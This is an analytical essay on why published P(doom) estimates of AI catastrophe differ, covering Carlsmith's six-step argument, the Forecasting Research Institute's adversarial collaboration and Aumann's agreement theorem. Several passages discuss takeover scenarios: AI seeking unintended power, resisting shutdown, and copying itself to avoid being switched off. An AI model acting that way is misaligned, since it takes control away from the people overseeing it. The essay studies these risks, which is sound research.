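Hinton's figure of 10–20% has been reported for more than one event. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported it as his estimate for human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quoted him giving the same range for the chance that AI systems "will take over". He could literally mean both only if he thought nearly every takeover would end in extinction. At Greenblatt's figure of one extinction in four takeovers, a 10–20% chance of takeover would mean a 2.5–5% chance of extinction. It seems more likely that Hinton uses one range for AI going terribly wrong and doesn't adjust it when an interviewer changes the wording.

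Hinton's other figure, more than 50%, is his own impression before he adjusts for the views of less worried colleagues. The adjustment divides his odds by at least four and perhaps by nine or more, since 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 10–20% is odds of between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. Hendrycks's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which is 16 to 36 times Hinton's odds at 10–20% but only four times his odds at 50%. If Hendrycks was giving his own impression, the comparison with 50% is fairer, and most of the apparent gap comes from the weight Hinton gives to other people's opinions.

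Deference can also hide disagreement. Suppose two colleagues privately put the risk at 5% and 65%, but each moves halfway towards their average of 35% before answering, so they report 20% and 50%. The gap between them has halved, although neither has learned anything about AI. If a journalist averages published figures to find out what experts think, some experts' opinions will count several times, once in their own answers and again in the answers of everyone who deferred to them.

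Each kind of figure has its use, but few interviewers ask for both. A minister who wants the best single estimate should probably prefer figures that take other people's views into account. Anyone who wants to know how much people's conclusions differ when they rely on their own reasoning needs their private impressions.

### The same question in another format

Even a fully specified event doesn't guarantee comparable answers. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. The respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI when asked for percentages. In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people the odds of events such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete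 the phrase "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No difference between groups of experts is nearly as large as these factors. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the low answers. Commenters on the Institute's announcement suggested separating the two by giving some people rare examples as percentages and others common examples as odds. The "1 in X" format may also push answers down because it is awkward for high probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is 80% likely would have to write "1 in 1.25".

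The experts' percentages may be less arbitrary than the public's. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had carefully formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed but asked how much less, since an effect a hundred times weaker would still be enormous.

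The format can explain the gap between experts and superforecasters only if it affected the two groups differently. Both groups answered in the same format, and if another format had divided every estimate by the same number, the ratio between the groups would be unchanged. The critic imagined a format that lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The medians for extinction by AI would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Nobody has shown that the experts are ten times as susceptible to the format, but the Institute's survey of the public can't rule it out.

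The tournament provides some evidence against such a large effect. Experts and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, and the superforecasters put extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%. Answering in percentages evidently didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers when they thought a risk was tiny. This makes it less likely that the experts' 3% for AI was just the smallest number that felt natural, although it doesn't show what they would have answered after reading about lightning and presidents.

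Comparisons between surveys are more vulnerable to the effects of answer format. The XPT's participants could type any number, while six of the seven ranges offered to the Harvard audience were above 5%. An undecided person may take such a list to mean that a sensible answer is somewhere in the middle. This could partly explain the difference between the audience's median of about 50% and the XPT's medians, along with the different events and assumptions.

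### Whether the figures hide as much as words do

King concludes from ambiguities like these that people should stop using the term P(doom). Two people who argue about their figures may really disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level AI, how quickly such AI would become superintelligent, or how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe, and the single number doesn't show which. King would instead name the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and use ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else.

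Christiano's figures support the complaint. Without changing his mind, he could truthfully have answered 11%, 22%, 46% or 80–90%, depending on what the questioner meant by doom and asked him to assume about prevention. Those answers span most of the range of figures that signatories have given.

Some published numbers didn't come from the person they're attributed to. Lists of P(doom) estimates show the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, at below 0.01%, because he once said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. He has also told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison would allow a much higher figure, since the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%.

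Narayanan and Kapoor object that readers also disagree about what a number means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so the numbers are no better than plain words. They praise the Statement on AI Risk for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with what it recommends.

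Khan's remark is a fair warning about how people use the figures, but it also shows an advantage of giving one. If she had only called herself an optimist, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have discovered how differently she used the word. A number can be as ambiguous as a sentence and may look more exact than it is, but it is easier to ask and answer "15% of what, and by when?" than "how optimistic?"

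Large gaps remain even when everyone answers the same well-specified question, which is the better reply to both objections. The XPT's participants answered such a question, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the results themselves. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. At least a quarter of these experts put the risk at 12% or more, while at least three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The question didn't specify future policy, so participants could still have made different assumptions about it. But then they would have disagreed about what governments and companies will do, which is also a disagreement about the future.

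## Where the remaining disagreement comes from

The XPT's participants all answered the same questions, and their forecasts still ended far apart. The final percentages don't show why, because a person can reach a low figure by doubting any one of several claims. Breaking the forecast into steps, with a probability for each, can show which claim they dispute.

### A forecast in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, considered one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

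| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
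| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate of about 5% covers only this route, so anyone who also fears the use of AI as a weapon would have to add to that figure. Carlsmith cautioned that he was assigning subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims.

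Suppose two readers accept Carlsmith's figures, except that one doubles the third to 80% and the other doubles the fifth. Both get a total of about 10% and would seem to agree. But the first thinks that safe AI is hard to build and that people would contain most failures, while the second thinks that safe AI is easier to build and that failures would be hard to contain. They would favour different research, but nobody could tell that from their totals. Anyone who tries to work backwards from a published P(doom) faces the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four components and offers combinations that fit well-known estimates, but describes them as rough guesses.

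Small differences at each step become large ones in the total:

| Probability given to every step | Total after six steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.07% |

If one person's estimate is three times another's at each of six steps, their overall estimate is 729 times as high. Commonly quoted overall estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report range from 0.00002%, for the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 75%, for Nate Soares. Six equal steps of about 95% would give 75%, and six of about 8% would give 0.00002%. The overall estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million, but these steps would differ by a factor of about 12, which is still a big disagreement but one that people can discuss. A single step close to zero could also produce the low estimate, so readers need to see the figure for each step.

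Once the steps are laid out, a critic can challenge one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would want the same means to reach them, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This idea is the main reason for expecting AI to seek power that nobody intended it to have. The paper argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the idea, and that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish one. A reader who agrees should lower the third or fourth of Carlsmith's figures but has no reason to change the first two.

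### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out where people actually disagree about AI risk, since dividing up a forecast shows only where they could. In this kind of study, opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the study brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics.

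Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

The format addressed several of the complaints about the XPT. Participants focused on one main question, and they talked to each other as well as writing. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts in three seminars. Over the eight weeks, the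 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. As in the XPT, a permanent loss of control to AI would not count by itself.

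| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start, and 208 times at the end. To reach 20%, a typical sceptic would still have needed almost eight independent observations, each twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that was not.

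Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Many of these changes had little to do with the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, or that they had thought harder about regulation. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, citing a public statement by leading figures as a reason to expect a serious response. This was evidently the Statement on AI Risk, which appeared the day before the study ended.

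### Whether they understood each other

The organisers considered four explanations for the gap. They began with the simplest, that the two groups hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. To test this, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups gave similar lists of the arguments on each side. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed the same points to them. Both groups named fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and commercial pressure to be careless as the best arguments for worry. Sceptics added that people should be very cautious about an extreme danger even if it is unlikely, an argument the concerned group hardly mentioned.

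Rosenberg and colleagues variously call this moderate and strong evidence against a misunderstanding. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned participants. Still, people who had spent 80 hours on the question and could state the opposing case were not simply unaware of it.

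### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into questions to forecast in ten minutes and four into questions to forecast in about an hour. Nearly all of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

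A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk. The median sceptic said that two AI disasters in succession, the second much deadlier, would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. Because sceptics thought the disasters were so unlikely, they expected to learn little from waiting to see whether they happened.

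The study's measure, the value of information, combines the two requirements. Let *u* be a person's present credence in catastrophe and *c* the chance that the answer to the crux is yes. If the answer would move the person to a new credence *x*, the size of that move is

D(x) = x log(x / u) + (1 − x) log((1 − x) / (1 − u))

and the value of the question is the average over both answers:

value = c × D(credence after yes) + (1 − c) × D(credence after no)

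The study's example is Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would go up to 28%, and if not, down to 15.7%. With logarithms to base ten, D is about 0.0080 for yes and 0.0027 for no. The value is therefore

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

An infallible oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, the maximum for any question. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, even though she expects it to change her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average. A question about cyberattacks was worth nothing to a participant called Eve (all the names are aliases), because she put the risk at 3% and would have stayed at 3% whatever the answer. That question comes from the data package for the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*.

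Alice's possible future credences also have to average to her present one, since 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%. If she expected to become more worried on balance, she should be more worried already. The same rule limits how open to persuasion a consistent sceptic can claim to be. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% later. One sceptic noticed during the study that he thought there was perhaps an even chance that the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He concluded that his forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold, to a figure that was still tiny.

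### What the answers could settle

For each pair of opponents, the organisers also calculated how much each question was expected to narrow the gap. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

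The headline result comes from the middle pair among the 121 possible ones, Yael from the concerned group and Blake from the sceptics.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | about 30 |
| If the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% | about 19 |

Yael thought a yes answer was 31.5% likely and Blake thought it was 15% likely, which the study combined into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap between them is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, which is why it found that the best short-term crux would close about 5% of the disagreement. A yes answer would widen the gap in percentage points. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which nobody finds the dangerous abilities and Yael worries a little less.

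Several common topics of public debate did worse. The median person's risk forecast in both groups was the same whether or not AI pushed American economic growth above 4% a year, the government required testing before release, or concern about AI split along party lines. Another question asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, but the answer would hardly change either group's risk forecast. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

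People don't reliably predict how they will react, though. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their view much, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention. Their median forecast of catastrophe after successive AI disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

The 5% is also the effect of learning the answer to only one question. Nobody asked participants what they would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the next few years could settle more of the dispute than any single answer would. But they seem unlikely to settle most of it, because for at least half of each group, even the best question for that person was worth only about 5% to 10% of what the oracle could tell them.

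### The next thousand years

The third explanation places the disagreement after 2030. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer time. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The typical country's rating was 5.7 in the early 2020s.)

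| Median chance of at least one such outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) rightly concluded from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. A forecast of 0.1% by 2100 therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster thinks AI is harmless.

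The two groups agree less than their figures of 40% and 30% make it seem, however, because they were probably worried about different outcomes. The concerned group's median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction before 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about humanity surviving in misery. They gave a 4% chance of this happening because people misuse AI, for example to run a surveillance state, and 2.5% of it happening without anyone intending it, compared with the concerned group's 2% and 1%. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% therefore seems to come from disasters that humanity survives. The survey had no separate question about extinction over the thousand years, so nobody can say how close the two groups are on that.

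A long horizon also can't explain the gap by 2100, but the survey helps show where it comes from. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said never.

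In follow-up conversations, sceptics explained how AI could be so capable in 2100 and still need another 350 years to take over. They said the last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones, as in the slow development of self-driving cars. AI's skill with physical objects, which it would need to control things in the world, might lag far behind its skill with words. People might also choose not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

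The two groups largely agree on Carlsmith's first premise and differ a little on the second. The big differences begin with the third, on what goals AI systems will have and whether anyone can stop them. Sceptics accepted that an AI could develop goals that led it to kill everyone, but saw these as a few among countless possible goals. Concerned participants replied that almost any goal would lead an AI to do this, because people use resources it could use for something else and might try to interfere.

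This also explains why two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same development. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if that happened and 14% if it didn't, because he thought AI capable of such growth would also be capable of great harm. Stella put it at 1% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The question counted only production under human control, so she took such growth as proof that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

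### Missing knowledge

*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and divides their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same categories can be applied to the adversarial collaboration, which settled its definitions in advance. Moral differences also seem to have been minor, at least among these 22 people, since several sceptics called their own low forecasts worryingly high. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." That leaves disagreements about facts and causes, and one obvious possibility is that one side knows something the other doesn't.

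A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, partly supports this. Many of the AI experts it surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and gave low estimates of the risk, and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent and gave high ones.

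The correlation may exist because reading about AI safety makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to read about it. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to study how it might deceive its makers. The Harvard poll gives some support to both explanations, since the people who knew least about the subject changed their views most after the talk but had started out about as worried as the rest.

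Ignorance is a poor explanation for the sceptics' views in the adversarial collaboration. They read the material, questioned experts and could list the arguments, and their median estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Some of them nevertheless sounded like Field's first camp. Eve called language models "models of language", not scheming minds, and other sceptics thought AI might remain a tool, much like the internet. A person can know all the arguments about dangerous agents and still doubt that they apply to the systems companies will build. Missing knowledge may therefore explain much of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, but much less of it among people who have studied the question.

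### Which past to learn from

The study's fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about matters beyond AI, including how to forecast. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the case at hand. The method works well if people agree on which events are similar.

Sceptics tended to start from humanity's long survival, the slow spread of new technology and earlier alarms that proved wrong, such as the fear that computers would fail in 2000. Concerned participants more often started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, the more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

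The choice of comparison can change a forecast. One concerned participant lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than expected. But this record is only useful to someone who already thinks the comparison is relevant. A sceptic who regards AI as a new machine rather than a new species has no reason to change a forecast because of it.

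Wesley, from the concerned group, tried to get past this on a call with Blake by imagining that a far cleverer alien species with no interest in people arrived on Earth. If Blake would be terrified, they could discuss whether AI was like the aliens, and if not, they disagreed about how hard humanity is to kill. Blake answered that the world is too complicated for such scenarios to unfold as planned. Wesley asked why that should be reassuring, since most of the other ways things could go needn't be good for people either. They ran out of time there. Both found the call useful, but neither could turn the disagreement into a question that would have an answer by 2030.

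*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, has an example that may help explain such exchanges. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1 in 6 is a reasonable answer. If someone asks whether a star could come up, you might reasonably say 4 in 6. The same knowledge supports both figures, which differ only in how you treat what you don't know. Blake seems to have counted mainly the dangers he saw good evidence for, while Wesley also counted those that nobody had ruled out. CSET suggests reporting the two figures separately, as belief and plausibility. Doing that for AI would show how much of a gap between two forecasters comes from how they treat what they don't know, but not which treatment is better.

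### Trust in long arguments

Sceptics were wary of any forecast that depended on a long theoretical argument. Blake said he was "deeply suspicious" that carefully worked-out scenarios would bear much relation to reality, and Gus wanted evidence rather than thought experiments. That helps explain their interest in METR's tests, because an AI that actually evaded shutdown would be observable evidence of a risk that had been theoretical.

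The contrast was especially clear on the question of whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, lower than any other question would have brought it, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. The sceptics' median had little room to fall, though, and seven of ten sceptics said they would be somewhat less concerned, so they didn't dismiss theory altogether.

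The way someone sets up a long argument can also push a forecast in either direction. Teshi, another concerned participant, pointed out that sceptics list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group lists the things that must all happen for humanity to survive. Someone who knows nothing about any of the steps and gives each an even chance gets a 1.6% risk of extinction from six steps of the first kind and 98.4% from six of the second, a difference due entirely to the setup.

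Carlsmith's argument has the first form, which may pull estimates down. People seldom give a step 99%, even when they hardly doubt it, and the number of steps is partly up to the writer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides closely related reasoning differently, with a separate claim about whether AI systems will know when they are in training. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration answered a series of questions from Carlsmith, and the answers implied a probability of about 0.002%, a hundredth of the 0.2% they had forecast directly. They had deliberately kept the direct forecast higher, partly because nobody can know what will happen so far ahead. After seeing the lower figure, they reduced their forecast to 0.1%. Using the calculation to check a forecast rather than replace it seems sensible.

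### Selection and motive

Some of the gap between 25% and 0.10% exists because the organisers recruited people who disagreed. They chose sceptics who still put the chance of extinction below 1% after the four-month XPT, which excluded anyone it had persuaded. The eight weeks therefore tested unusually firm sceptics, and a random group of superforecasters might have moved more. Selection explains the initial size of the gap, but not why each side kept its view after meeting capable people who held the other.

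Loyalty to one's own group could explain the remaining disagreement. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would have given the alignment researchers' change of mind no weight. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, which would be reasonable. But Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't rule out simple deference, which can let a shared mistake last a long time in a group that trusts only its own members.

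Temperament may also matter. Sceptics met deadlines more often and spent more time on each question, and some early readers of the study guessed that concerned participants were more open to new experiences, but nobody tested participants' personalities. Both sides have motives for their views, which are just as hard to measure. A safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real, and a superforecaster's reputation depends on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

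None of these influences can explain the differences within each group. At the end of the study, the concerned participants' forecasts still ranged from 2.4% to 55%, even though the organisers had found many of them through the same network. In odds, that is a factor of about 50. The sceptics' highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest and, at 2%, was close to the lowest forecast in the concerned group.

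## Whether seeing the numbers changed anyone's position

The two sides of the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates for eight weeks, but most participants barely changed their own. Whether they were being stubborn depends on how a reasonable person should respond to someone else's estimate, and a theorem from the 1970s sets a demanding standard for that.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who have the same prior, meaning the same credences before either has seen any evidence, and who then learn different things. He proved that if their new credences are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge here means that both people know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Two people who tell each other their figures and trust each other meet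 this condition, even if they don't share their evidence.

In Aumann's example, two people start out believing that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The first now gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and the second gives it 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a passage from "Are Disagreements Honest?" on Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the general point that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

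A summary can leave out how much evidence there was. Suppose each person tosses the coin four times, and one sees three heads and the other three tails. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3. But neither knows how many tosses the other made, so each may give more weight to their own. Aumann accepted that one exchange might not make them agree in such a case. They would have to announce their revised figures, revise again, and continue until the figures matched.

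People can learn even from someone who doesn't change their estimate, as another of Aumann's examples shows when restated with cards. A dealer draws a card numbered from 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann hears whether the card is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Ben hears only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann says 1/2 and Ben, who knows it isn't the 4, says 1/3. Ann already knew Ben would say that, so she stays at 1/2. If she had been told "upper half", Ben's 1/3 would have shown her that the card was the 3, and she would have dropped to zero. Because she doesn't, Ben can tell the card is in the lower half, and he moves to 1/2.

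Later work showed that the announced figures can follow almost any path before they match, so a round in which nobody changes their figure doesn't prove that anyone is unreasonable. Scott Aaronson has studied how quickly such exchanges converge.

Under the theorem, two ideal reasoners could not remain at 20% and 0.12% after eight weeks of talking, so at least one of its conditions must not have been met.

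The most doubtful condition is the shared prior. A forecaster who starts from humanity's long survival and one who starts from the large animals that humans wiped out have different credences before they look at any evidence about AI. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's credences should differ only if their information does. Aumann thought the theorem might count against that view, because people who respect each other keep disagreeing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also single out identical priors as the problematic assumption. They add that it can be hard to make people's honest estimates common knowledge. This is a problem for published P(doom) figures, because they often refer to different events and some people offer them as warnings more than forecasts.

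Each person must also believe that the other reasons well. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and the psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people might ignore information because it is unpleasant. Both suspicions are common in arguments about AI. In the XPT and the adversarial collaboration, everyone answered the same question and could see the other side's answers, so the groups probably kept disagreeing mainly because they had different priors and doubted each other's judgment.

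### When an equally informed person disagrees

Philosophers have asked how imperfect reasoners should respond to disagreement. They usually discuss peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the conciliatory view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move a good part of the way towards the peer's credence. On the steadfast view, someone who has reasoned well from the evidence may keep their own credence.

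A standard argument for conciliation uses the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answers. A person who always trusted their own answer in such cases would eventually conclude, from the disagreements alone, that they were better at arithmetic than their friend.

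The best argument on the steadfast side is that the two friends are in different positions once their arithmetic is taken into account. One of them may have done the sum correctly, and a correct sum is good evidence for its answer. Suppose the evidence about AI supports a risk of 5%, and one person sees this while another misjudges it and says 65%. If they meet in the middle at 35%, the first person has moved away from what the evidence supports because the other made a mistake.

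Peers are harder to identify on AI risk than on a restaurant bill. Two people who disagree about the risk usually also disagree about how hard alignment is, which historical comparisons are relevant and whether to trust long arguments. Each can treat the other's answers to those questions as signs of poor judgment. This reasoning is self-serving because it relies on the opinions in dispute, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions that could settle whose judgment is better.

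Peers who want to compromise also have to choose how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average of Aaronson's 2% and Hendrycks's 80% is 41%. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which moves each person's odds by the same factor, gives a probability of about 22%.

Even so, not moving at all is hard to defend. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant ended at 20%. If the sceptics had been averaging their own figure with the other side's, that shift would imply that they gave the other side's figure about 0.1% of the weight.

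0.12 = (1 − w) × 0.10 + w × 20, so w ≈ 0.001

A typical sceptic who gave even a 10% chance that the concerned group had the right figure would have raised their estimate to about 2%. The implied weight is larger on the odds scale, at about 3%, but still small. The sceptics may have already taken some account of their opponents' views before the study began. But even if their entire final estimate came from doing so, the ordinary average implies a weight of at most 0.6%. A person could reasonably think the other side was probably wrong without being that sure.

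### Numbers, reasons and events

A person might revise an estimate after learning someone else's number, after hearing the reasons for it, or in response to events. Participants in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration got both numbers and reasons, and the two groups' medians did not move far in either study. Numbers or reasons alone are therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, at least on people who already knew the subject. Some of the small movement was a response to events, such as the growing political attention to AI.

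Reasons seem to matter more to people who haven't heard them before. At the Harvard talk, the people who had heard least about the subject changed their positions most.

Small changes of position are also normal when scientists collaborate with their opponents on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) collects the views of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often ended with a more detailed idea of when each side was right. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another admitted that a choice in their own team's analysis had caused part of the conflict between the two sides' results. Unlike forecasters of extinction, these scholars had new experimental data to argue over. All had finished or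 nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out people whose collaborations collapsed.

Researchers could separate the effect of numbers from that of reasons by showing some participants only their peers' figures and others only their peers' arguments. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI risk. The closest established technique is the Delphi method, which Aumann mentioned as a practical way to bring credences together. A panel of experts used it to assess AI risks in three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They rated each risk anonymously, saw how their peers had reasoned and could then revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous name, but participants who see an argument and a rating together still can't say which one led them to revise.

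Other people's alarm can also make someone look into the subject in the first place. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, describes this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had always worried more about climate change, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was never released, and his views changed little. By his own account, he was raising objections that people who knew the subject had long been able to answer.

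Gowers changed his mind about looking further because Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He also learned disturbing details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He doesn't say how much each of these three causes contributed.

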